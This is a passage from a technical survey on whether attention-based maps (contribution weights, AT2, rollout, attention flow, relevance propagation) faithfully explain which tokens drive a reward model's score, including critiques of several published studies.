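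On the mathematics problems, contribution weights beat both raw and value-weighted attention in every model and at every removal rate. Removing their top tokens did more damage than removing the top tokens from either other method, and removing their bottom tokens did less. Raw attention did worst. Multiplying it by length helped, and adding alignment helped more. The paper shows these margins only as curves, so it is hard to give a single figure for them. The margins narrowed when tokens were ranked across all layers together.

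The main tests protected sink tokens from removal, which favoured raw attention. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while deleting tokens by contribution weight produced a much smoother decline. Zeroing a sink's value removes the vector that counteracts drift in every head, so the collapse shows that the mechanism depends on the sink. It isn't evidence about the meaning of the text at that position, so it doesn't prove that attention had found the most important tokens.

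Contribution weights need to be changed for use with a reward model because they measure how much each token adds in the direction of the layer's own output, which may have little to do with reward. In a two-dimensional example with the reward direction along the first axis, suppose one token adds (0, 3) to the scoring position and another adds (1, 0). The output is (1, 3), with squared length 10, so the contribution weights are 9/10 and 1/10. But the entire direct contribution to the score comes from the second token.

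In the last layer, projecting onto $w_r$ is better and gives the signed contributions $\alpha_{t,j} c_j$. In earlier layers, projecting onto the layer's own output may be better, because later layers can use directions that the reward head would ignore. The evidence for contribution weights comes entirely from next-word prediction, and the tests averaged each token's importance over all later positions. For a reward model, the test would have to be run only at the position where the score is computed, and measure the change in score instead of perplexity.

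### Learning how much each head should count

The other approach keeps the raw weights and learns from experiments which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their method AT2. It gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and estimates the influence of token $j$ as

$$\hat{e}_j = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha_j^{\ell h}$$

where $\alpha_j^{\ell h}$ is the average weight that the positions producing a sentence give to token $j$. To fit the coefficients, they took 2,000 texts and made 32 altered versions of each. Every version hid a random half of the tokens, on average, by blocking attention to them in all layers. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed estimates for the visible tokens correlated as well as possible with the measured probability of the model's original sentence, after converting that probability to an unbounded scale.

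They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In one test, they removed the five tokens with the highest estimates and measured the fall in the sentence's log probability. In another, they removed random sets of tokens and checked whether the summed estimates predicted the results. AT2 beat the gradient baseline and plain averaging over heads on both tests. Averaging did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each text using dozens of removals. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself, so they seem to capture something stable about the heads.

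This complicates the conclusion from the older debate, because averaging may be partly responsible for the poor agreement between average attention and causal effects. The weights can contain the information even if a heat map of their mean looks arbitrary, but finding it required the removal experiments that the heat map was supposed to replace.

Nobody seems to have fitted such coefficients for a reward head. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, using each head's average attention to a region to predict the effect of blocking that region. Its target is also the text that the model generates.

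Replacing the sentence's probability with the reward score would be simple, since the score is already unbounded and needs no conversion. The sign of each effect is harder to handle. Hiding a relevant passage usually makes a sentence that depends on it less likely, so AT2 can use one coefficient per head. In a reward model, the same head may attend to a correct claim in one response and a false date in another. Attention weights are never negative, so a positive coefficient would credit the head's tokens with raising the score in both cases. One could fit the coefficients to the absolute effects and discard the sign. A better option might be to replace $\alpha_j^{\ell h}$ with the signed contribution $\alpha_{t,j}^{\ell h} c_j^{\ell h}$. Setting every coefficient to 1 would then give the direct contributions, and other values would account for how later layers process each head's output.

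AT2 only has to be fitted once, but with 2,000 texts and 32 versions of each, this takes 64,000 runs of the model, as many as leave-one-out needs for about 356 responses of 179 tokens. After that, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass per text, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. It would suit someone who wants token effects for 100,000 responses, provided that they check the estimates against exact removals on responses not used in the fitting. Like Shapley values, the fitted coefficients would depend on how the reward model scores texts with about half of their tokens missing.

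## Tracing attention through many layers with rollout and flow

The maps so far show which positions the scoring position attends to, but in the upper layers of a reward model, each of those positions mixes information from several words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and attention flow treats the weights as capacities in a flow network. Both need only the attention weights from one run of the model.

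### From attention matrices to a map

Both methods first reduce each layer to a single matrix. They average the attention matrices of all the heads into one matrix $W_\ell$, in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. Then they add the residual path. A layer adds the output of its attention to the vectors $V$ that are already there, which Abnar and Zuidema write as $V + W_\ell V = (W_\ell + I)V$, with $I$ the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

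$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

In this picture, each position keeps half of its own content and takes the other half from wherever it attends.

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The scoring position's row of $R$ gives every input token a share, and the shares sum to one.

Suppose a text has three tokens and each position attends equally to itself and to everything before it. Then every layer has the same two matrices:

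$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last token's row is (0.17, 0.17, 0.67) after one layer and (0.32, 0.24, 0.44) after two. The first token's 0.32 is a sum over three paths. Its content can reach the last position directly in the second layer (1/6 × 1), through the second position (1/6 × 1/4), or directly in the first layer and then be carried forward through the second (2/3 × 1/6).

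Flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must also share its capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm, run once for each input token, finds the most that can pass between the scoring position and that token. In the two-layer example, the three paths to the first token share no pipes and each can carry 1/6, so the flow is 0.50. The flows for the second and third tokens are 0.33 and 0.67. These values don't sum to one because each is calculated separately, with the whole network's capacity available for that token.

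The table continues the example to greater depths.

| Layers | Rollout (first, second, third token) | Flow (first, second, third token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.9998, 0.0002, 0.000002 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 |

Over as many layers as Skywork has, rollout gives the first token about 99.98% of the total, even though every position attended evenly. Flow also comes to favour the first token, but much less strongly.

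Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(dn^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 179 tokens, these expressions equal about a million and a trillion, respectively.

### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads to read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". The model made its prediction at a special classification token, much as a reward model computes its score at the end marker. It was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 sentences, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average Spearman correlation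 between these effects and each kind of map, computed up to each layer.

| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, both methods agree with the measured effects much better than raw attention does. They also agree better with input gradients (0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, against 0.46). But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69 without any tracing. A single early layer, where the words are still unmixed, can therefore rival these methods, and comparing rollout only with the last layer makes rollout look better than it is.

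Adding half the identity matrix raises the classification token's weight in its own row but doesn't change the order of the other tokens. If Abnar and Zuidema included the classification token in the correlation, the change in its rank alone must account for the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column. A reward model's end marker gets the same boost in every layer, which is another reason to leave it out of the comparison.

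The gains were much smaller on a pretrained model. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the last-layer correlations with gradients on film review sentences were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation was about 0.2 across only 100 texts, so the improvement may be noise.

None of these models had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema used GPT-2's layers but removed the mask, and they warn that both methods will be biased towards the initial tokens in a decoder. This warning applies to reward models because they are decoders.

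### Why the weight drifts to the first token

Reading rollout as a random walk helps explain the drift. The walk starts at the scoring position in the last layer and moves down one layer at each step. At each step, it has a one-half chance of staying at the same position, and otherwise it moves to a position sampled from the attention weights. A token's rollout share is the probability that the walk ends at that token. The causal mask prevents moves to later positions, and the first position can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches the first position never leaves.

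The walk is more likely to reach the first token in a deeper model. With uniform attention, a walk from the last of 179 tokens takes 13.5 layers on average to reach the first, less than half the depth of Skywork. An attention sink at the first token would lower that average.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this must happen in a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual path. If the weights of the network stay within certain bounds, the softmax gives every permitted position at least some minimum attention $\epsilon > 0$. The cumulative share of token $j$ after $t$ layers is then at most

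$$C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^t$$

for some constant $C$, whatever the text says. Every token except the first therefore fades exponentially. The bound falls faster for later tokens, because they have more earlier positions to lose weight to.

Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens also work against it. For an encoding that lowers the pre-softmax score by $m$ for each token of distance, Wu and colleagues find that the cumulative weight after $t$ layers peaks roughly $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 12 tokens back after 8 layers and 49 after 32, so the bias towards recent tokens weakens with depth. They also trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task in which the answer was equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks retrieved early items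 better than late ones with every encoding they tried.

The drift toward the first position makes standard rollout nearly useless for a reward model, because that position holds the start token, which carries no information about the response. Excluding the start token and rescaling the rest doesn't help much. In the 32-layer example, the second token would then hold about 99% of the remaining weight, and in a chat template that token is usually fixed too.

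Abnar and Zuidema suggest normalising by how many positions can attend to each token. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, tried this for flow in decoders, requiring that every token get the same value when all connections have the same capacity. In such a network with at least two layers, a token's flow is proportional to the number of positions from that token to the target, counting both ends, so dividing by this number would meet the requirement. The divisor printed in the paper for the token at position $m$ is $1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$. Since $m$ cancels out, the formula as printed divides every token's flow in a text by the same number and removes none of the bias.

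### How strong the residual path really is

The proof by Wu and colleagues leaves out the residual path, and one might hope that rollout's half identity matrix prevents the collapse. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that it only delays it. They give attention a weight $\lambda_\ell$ in each layer and the residual path the rest:

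$$A_\ell = (1 - \lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell W_\ell$$

Under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, rollout collapses onto the first token as network depth goes to infinity if and only if the sum of the weights $\lambda_\ell$ is infinite. The sum is infinite whenever every layer has the same positive weight, such as one half.

Herasimchyk and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly each position influences the next-word prediction in ten language models, averaging over many texts of 256 tokens. The influence was spread widely rather than concentrated on the first token, and it was often highest at both ends of the text. They then measured how far rollout's weight would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to match these profiles. The average distance across 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.62 without a residual path and 0.60 when the path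 was given the fixed half weight that Abnar and Zuidema introduced. Their correction therefore barely helps at these depths.

The distance fell to 0.09 when they estimated $\lambda_\ell$ from the model itself. Their estimate compares the lengths of the vectors before the attention part ($X$), in its output ($U$), and after adding the two:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X + U \rVert + \lVert U \rVert - \lVert X \rVert}{2\,\lVert X + U \rVert}$$

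If $X$ has length 10 and $U$ has length 2 at a right angle to it, the sum has length 10.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.11, far below one half. In the three-token example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in all 32 layers gives the first token 72% instead of 99.98%. This change is worth making before using rollout on a reward model, since it requires only the lengths of vectors that the model already computes.

Herasimchyk and colleagues, however, compared average profiles over positions and did not try to explain single predictions, so their results don't establish that the corrected rollout finds the right words. For five of the ten models, they removed the content from the attention scores, so the map could not depend on any word in the text. It still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured profile. Much of a position's average influence evidently follows from the architecture. A rollout map of one response can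 therefore partly agree with causal effects just by having the right overall shape, so the control for position is especially important here.

### What both methods leave out

Even with the right residual strength, the maps describe a much simpler model than the one that produced the score. Writing the attention output as $W_\ell V$ assumes that value vectors and output matrices pass everything on unchanged, so a sink with a tiny value vector still counts at its full attention weight. The maps also omit the MLPs. If an MLP in layer 12 responds strongly to a false date and barely to a correct one, the map is the same in both cases unless later attention also differs.

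Averaging the heads hides which of them matter. Abnar and Zuidema describe a single-head version of rollout, which multiplies that head's matrix by the averaged rollout of the layers below. Metzger and colleagues instead follow one head number through every layer, assuming that heads with the same number tend to do the same task in each layer, though they advise interpreting the results with care. This assumption is hard to defend because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in one layer, together with all their weights, leaves the output of an ordinary multi-head model unchanged but can produce a very different map.

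The matrices have no negative entries, so their products and flows can't be negative either. Rollout therefore can't show that a token lowered the score, or that one layer cancelled another's effect. If layer 10 writes information about "Sydney" to the scoring position and layer 20 erases it, both layers add to the token's share.

The most basic omission in rollout and flow is the reward direction $w_r$, which neither method uses. Replacing $w_r$ with $-w_r$ in a trained reward model reverses every preference but leaves the attention weights, and therefore the map, unchanged. This is arguably acceptable for a map without signs, since the sizes of the causal effects also stay the same. But even an unsigned map should differ between reward heads that measure different things. If one head scores accuracy and another scores politeness from the same final vector, a wrong date may affect only the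 first score and an insult only the second. Rollout gives both scores the same map, which can't be faithful to both.

In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) studied why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They used raw attention and attention flow to check whether information about the negation reached the part of the model that generates the translation. They found no deficiency that could help detect or repair the errors, and concluded that the errors are not simply caused by a lack of transferred information. That may be right, but attention flow measures only the capacity of the routes between tokens, so the negation could still have been lost in a value vector or an MLP along the way. Likewise, a reward model could score "It is not Sydney" as if the "not" were missing and still have a normal flow map.

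### Flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, defend flow on theoretical grounds. They treat tokens as players in a cooperative game and prove that each token's flow is its Shapley value under three conditions. All the players must come from the same layer, such as the input layer. The payoff for a group of players must be the total flow that passes through them. The flow must be calculated once, on the complete graph, and not recalculated when a player is missing.

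Under these conditions, blocking a token removes exactly the flow that ran through it, whichever other tokens are present. The token's contribution is therefore the same in every order, so its average contribution over all orders equals that flow.

Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers. Suppose the only route from two tokens to the target runs through one node. That node gives each token a weight of 0.5, and the target gives the node a weight of 0.5, so at most 0.5 can pass in total. A single calculation may split this between the tokens in any way, so two tokens in identical situations can get different values, which violates the symmetry that Shapley values should have. If the flow is recalculated for every group of tokens, each token adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to a Shapley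 value of 0.25.

Computing a separate flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, gives both tokens 0.5. Metzger and colleagues show that these values are also Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' separate flows. They rightly call this result trivial, because any list of numbers, including raw attention weights, becomes a list of Shapley values once the payoff is defined as their sum. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that no game has attention weights as its Shapley values, outside degenerate cases, but their proof considers only one way of summing the weights into a payoff.

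The result is even weaker for a reward model. All the flow must leave from the scoring position, whose weights sum to one, so at most one unit can pass. Rollout sends exactly one unit to the inputs without exceeding any capacity, so it is also a maximum flow. By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument, its shares are then Shapley values too, although they say that rollout can't produce Shapley values. The total payoff is 1 for every response, whether the reward model scores it 5 or −5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't do so with a single target position, because the total is then always 1.

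The removal game described earlier is the relevant one for a reward score, because its payoff is the score with only some of the tokens visible. Hiding tokens changes the attention weights, the value vectors and everything the MLPs compute, but the flow game keeps the attention graph of the full text and never uses the score. A token that never affects the score, whichever other tokens are hidden, therefore has a Shapley value of 0 in the removal game but a flow above 0, because softmax gives every permitted position some weight. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky present the guarantee of zero for irrelevant players as one of the main attractions of Shapley values, but in the flow game it covers only tokens that don't affect the flow.

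### Rollout in models with one output

The closest published case to a reward model comes from medicine. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers to predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, each a token. A linear layer turns the final vector into one number, $w \cdot \xi + b$, just as a reward head does. Unlike a reward model, these transformers have no causal mask and average over all positions to get the final vector.

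Their mathematical result concerns how similar the rows of the rollout matrix are. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$, half the largest total difference between any two rows, which is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when two rows have no overlap. If $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the average row, so rollout shows nearly the same map for every position. In the trained models, $\kappa$ fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Prediction accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the convergence was not a sign that the deeper models had learned more.

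This result gives a second explanation for the drift under a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0, 0, …). If all the rows become alike, they must all become like that one. Without a mask, the common profile can take other shapes. In the age models, it was about eight times as far from uniform after training as before, so it depends on what the model learned.

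Biccari and colleagues claim only that rollout describes how attention passes weight between tokens. They state that its scores are neither causal effects nor faithful attributions of the prediction, because rollout omits value and output projections, normalisation and MLPs. Their comparison with gradient-based attributions partly supports this. Across all 72 measurements, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero at every depth. The rankings agreed better at the top, where between 50 and 78% of rollout's six highest measurements were also among the six highest by gradients, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Rollout may therefore identify some of the important inputs in a model without a mask, but its order for the rest was almost no guide to the gradient ranking. This is weak evidence either way, because they used only one medical dataset and did not test whether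 removing a measurement changed the prediction.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations of models that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They blanked out image regions from the most to the least important and computed the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. Rollout on a vision transformer scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map, scored 0.432 to 0.525 on three other networks. Because the networks differ along with the methods, the gap can't be attributed to rollout alone, and the order reversed when they blurred the regions instead of blanking them. A more direct method, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, beat rollout in the blanking test, scoring about 0.1 on all four networks.

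### Adding values, gradients and relevance

Several refinements still trace through the layers but include more of the model in the matrices. The smallest change replaces the attention weights with the size of each position's contribution. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this step to ALTI, a method by Ferrando and colleagues (2022). ALTI builds each layer's matrix from the vectors that the value and output projections produce, which corrects the treatment of sinks. The entries still have no sign and don't depend on the reward direction.

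Gradients bring in the reward direction. Chefer and colleagues (2021), as Jia and colleagues describe their work, combine the gradients of attention weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Applied to a reward model, their matrix for layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads would be

$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( \nabla_{W_{\ell h}} r \odot S_{\ell h} \big)^{+}$$

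Here $W_{\ell h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, and $S_{\ell h}$ holds their relevance scores. The gradient $\nabla_{W_{\ell h}} r$ gives the slope of the score with respect to each weight, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. The method then multiplies the matrices of all layers, as rollout does. Unlike rollout, it doesn't treat all heads alike, because a head whose attention doesn't affect the score has a gradient near zero and contributes almost nothing. The gradient also depends on the value vectors, all later MLPs and $w_r$, so two different reward heads get different maps.

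Setting negative products to zero discards information, which matters more for reward models than for classifiers. In the earlier example of a head attending to four tokens, the false date contributed −0.80 and the other three tokens had smaller, positive contributions. If the attention weights replace $S_{\ell h}$, the products in the last layer are exactly these contributions. The plus sign changes −0.80 to 0, so the token with the largest contribution in magnitude vanishes from the map. Running the method again on $-r$ restores that token but removes the other three, so both maps are always needed. The method also still uses the identity matrix to represent the residual path at a fixed strength.

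AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the attention graph with an extended form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It adds rules for the operations that make transformers difficult, including the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, and normalisation. It propagates relevance backwards from the score through the attention, the MLPs and the residual path in the proportions that the model computed in that run, and it preserves the sign of the relevance. In principle this accounts for everything rollout omits. The results still depend on the chosen rules, such as how to divide relevance between an attention weight and the value it multiplies, and no rule can show what the model would have done with a different text.

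Little remains of the original proposal to explain a prediction by attention weights alone, because both refinements also need a backward pass from the score. The plain gradient estimate of token effects needs a backward pass too, so the refinements justify their added complexity only if their ranking of a response's tokens is closer to the ranking by exact leave-one-out effects.

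## What experiments on reward models show

Four studies of reward models come close to comparing attention with leave-one-out effects, but none ranks the tokens of a response by both measures. One measured how much attention long stretches of a conversation receive. Another compared attention with token weights from a method other than leave-one-out, a third compared layers instead of tokens, and the last turned attention weights into training rewards.

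### Attention to the context

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, argue that reward models take too little account of the context, meaning everything before the response. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. Its input was a start marker, the context, an end marker, the response and a second end marker. The model computed the score at the second end marker, and they averaged the attention weights from that position over groups of four layers. The table adds up the attention shares they report, in percent (some rows sum to 101 because of rounding).

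| Layers | Start and end markers | Whole context | Last fifth of the context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 66 | 22 | 7 | 13 |
| 5–8 | 89 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 9–12 | 81 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 13–16 | 82 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 17–20 | 81 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| 21–24 | 67 | 22 | 7 | 11 |
| 25–28 | 60 | 20 | 7 | 20 |

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the four nearest the score are missing, including the one that Chan and colleagues used for their token rewards.

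In six of the seven groups of layers, the context got at least as much attention as the response. Dou and colleagues nonetheless take the context's small share of attention as a sign that the model relies mainly on the response. The same reasoning would imply that the model neglects the response too.

Most of the attention went to the start and end markers. The start marker received 33 to 49% and can't carry information about the text. The end marker received 27 to 40%, which is harder to interpret. In the published map, it sits between the context and the response, so its vector can summarize the whole conversation up to that point. If it does, much of the model's attention to the context passes through this marker, and the context's true share could be more than twice what the table shows. If the marker is only a sink, the table's figure is correct. The length of the marker's value vector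 would help distinguish these cases, but Dou and colleagues don't report it.

To see how much the context matters, they removed it gradually from the beginning and counted how often the model still gave the preferred response the higher score. Both responses in a pair lost the same context, so the comparison stayed fair. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it gone, 68.5% with 90% gone and 61.8% with 97% gone. Guessing would be right half the time. Removing the first 90% of the context therefore reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about a sixth, and removing the next 7% took away another 30% of the original advantage.

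The steep fall at the end suggests that the model does rely on context, although Dou and colleagues conclude that it has learned to judge responses mostly without it. The last tenth of a conversation usually contains the user's latest request, and when they had GPT-4o mark the segments that matter for judging the responses, those segments clustered at the end. The early turns may be irrelevant to most comparisons in this dataset.

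Attention and effect do agree in one respect. The last fifth of the context received at least as much attention as any other fifth in every group of layers, and the end of the context also mattered most for accuracy. But a general preference for recent tokens would produce this match whatever the words were, so the result doesn't show that attention tracks effect once position is controlled for. The experiment also can't compare the context with the response, because without the response the two inputs of a pair are identical and no reward model can do better than chance.

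They also rewrote contexts by hand so that a good response no longer fitted. In one conversation, a user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal planning scored 3.06. When they changed the question to ask about reducing environmental impact, the same response scored 2.91. Scores under different prompts have no common zero point, so this drop of 0.15 has no fixed meaning.

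In another conversation, a user who needed a laptop for office work got a list of gaming laptops, which the reward model scored at 1.52. The score rose to 2.36 when the final question no longer mentioned office work. Dou and colleagues count this as neglect of the context, since the user had mentioned work earlier. It could equally be evidence that the model's score is sensitive to the wording of the last question.

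A stronger test used RPR, a dataset in which each question comes with two scenarios that reverse which of two responses is better. Comparing preferences doesn't require scores to share a zero point. The model's preference switched correctly in only 19% of cases, so the scenario evidently had little influence on most of its preferences. Dou and colleagues don't report whether the model attended more to the scenario when its preference switched.

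They made a similar comparison on RMB, a benchmark for reward models, and report that the model attends more to the context when it judges a pair correctly. Their maps can't show this, because the weights over the context's ten segments sum to about one in both groups. The maps therefore show how attention was spread within the context, but not how much the context received in total. The spread does differ between the groups. In layers 5 to 8, the first two segments got 37% of the context's attention in correctly judged pairs and 16% in the others. But the two groups also consist of different texts, which could explain this difference even if it is unrelated to the model's accuracy.

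### Training a reward model to attend to relevant text

Dou and colleagues went on to train a reward model, AttnRM, to attend more to the parts of the context that matter. A language model first marked which of ten segments were relevant. Training then maximised

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) + \beta \bar{Z} - \gamma \bar{J}$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average attention score of the relevant tokens, $\bar{J}$ measures how unevenly the attention falls on them, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two terms. The second term is there because the model could otherwise raise the average by attending very strongly to a few tokens.

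AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7% on four sets of preference data from outside the training distribution. Language models trained with AttnRM also did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, they won 62% and lost 29% of comparisons on summaries, and won 38% and lost 22% on requests for help.

This is reasonable evidence that attention affects what a reward model computes, but not that an attention map ranks tokens correctly, because the training changed the model's other parameters along with its attention, and nobody measured the effect of any token before or after training.

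It is unclear whether the improvement came from attending to relevant segments. The paper has no control trained to attend to randomly chosen segments. The closest comparison is a version that raised attention to the whole context. Excluding ties, that version won 57.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model on familiar prompts, while the version with GPT-4o's labels won 63.8%. The published percentages are in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 comparisons, many of them ties. If so, the 95% intervals are about ±11 and ±9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

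The printed formula for $\bar{Z}$ averages the query-key products before the softmax, although the text describes softmax attention. Adding the same positive amount to every position's product would raise $\bar{Z}$ without changing any attention weight. Dou and colleagues report that attention to the context did increase, so the model can't have raised $\bar{Z}$ in this way alone.

AttnRM's heat maps deserve less trust than those of an ordinary reward model. Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to attend less to certain words while still relying on them, which hid that reliance. AttnRM is instead trained to attend more to segments that a language model rates as relevant, so its heat maps will tend to highlight those segments even where they have little effect on the score. This training makes the maps more plausible, but finding out whether it also makes them more faithful would take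 a separate test.

### Token weights that agree with leave-one-out

The closest thing to a test for single tokens is a paper about training, *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025). It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO weights every token in both responses equally in the loss. The modified method, OTPO, gives more weight to tokens that have a close counterpart in the other response.

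It finds these counterparts by optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Let $h_i$ be the last-layer vector of token $i$ in the preferred response and $h'_j$ that of token $j$ in the rejected one. The method looks for amounts $\Gamma_{ij}$ to move between the tokens that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h'_j \rVert$$

plus penalties that smooth the plan and keep the weights from straying too far from equality. The weight of token $i$ is then proportional to $\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}$. In one example, both responses name Paris as the French capital. The tokens of "The capital of France is Paris" get weights above 1.5, while "known for its art", which has no counterpart, gets less than 0.7.

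To see whether the transport weights made sense, Li and colleagues replaced the tokens of a response with a padding token one at a time, reran the reward model ArmoRM, and recorded the proportional drop in the score. These leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights. Within one response, dividing by the original score doesn't change the correlation if that score is positive, because the divisor is the same for every token.

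A correlation of 0.76 is high for two methods with so little in common. But the paper doesn't state which correlation coefficient it used or how many responses it calculated the correlation from, and it shows only one example. ArmoRM and the language model that supplied the vectors also come from Llama 3, so part of the agreement may be due to their shared origin.

Leave-one-out can show that a phrase found in both responses has a large effect on each score, but that phrase can't be the reason one of them won. Suppose naming Paris adds 3 points to both responses and a rambling aside lowers the second one's score by 1 point. "Paris" should dominate a heat map of either response, but the whole gap between the scores comes from the aside. Explaining a preference, rather than a score, requires comparing effects across the two responses.

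Li and colleagues then computed, for each attention head in ArmoRM, the Spearman correlation between the transport weights and the last token's attention weights. Most of the highest correlations were in the middle layers, with lower ones above and below. They show the results in a heat map but give no values in the text. ArmoRM has over a thousand heads, so a few high correlations would occur by chance, but those would be unlikely to cluster in the middle layers.

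At this point they had ArmoRM's attention weights and ArmoRM's leave-one-out effects, and correlating one with the other would have been a direct test. Instead, they compared each with the transport weights, and suggest on that basis that the middle layers link the contributions of single tokens to the explanation of the whole score. That doesn't follow, because two correlations leave the third largely open. If $a$ is the correlation between leave-one-out and transport weights, and $b$ the one between transport weights and attention, the correlation $c$ between leave-one-out and attention can lie anywhere in the range

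$$ab - \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

provided that all three are of the same kind and cover the same tokens. With $a = 0.76$ and, purely for illustration, $b = 0.5$, the range is 0.38 ± 0.56, or −0.18 to 0.94. The head's attention could match the causal effects almost perfectly or run slightly against them. Guaranteeing that $c$ is even positive would take a $b$ above 0.65, and guaranteeing a $c$ of 0.5 would take a $b$ of about 0.94.

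The result still gives some reason to include the middle layers when testing attention against leave-one-out in a reward model of this family.

### Contributions compared with patching

Nadaf tested a different kind of explanation, the direct contributions $w_r \cdot \text{attn}_\ell$ and $w_r \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell$ of each layer's attention and MLP. If these contributions explain the score, components with large contributions should also have large causal effects.

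Nadaf used activation patching to measure the causal effect of each component in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. For a pair of responses, he ran the model on the preferred one but replaced one component's output, such as that of the attention part of layer 11, with its output for the rejected response. Everything downstream then ran as usual, and the drop in the score was the component's effect. Nadaf ranked each model's 64 components (32 attention parts and 32 MLPs) by the size of their contributions and by the size of their patching effects. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings.

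| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

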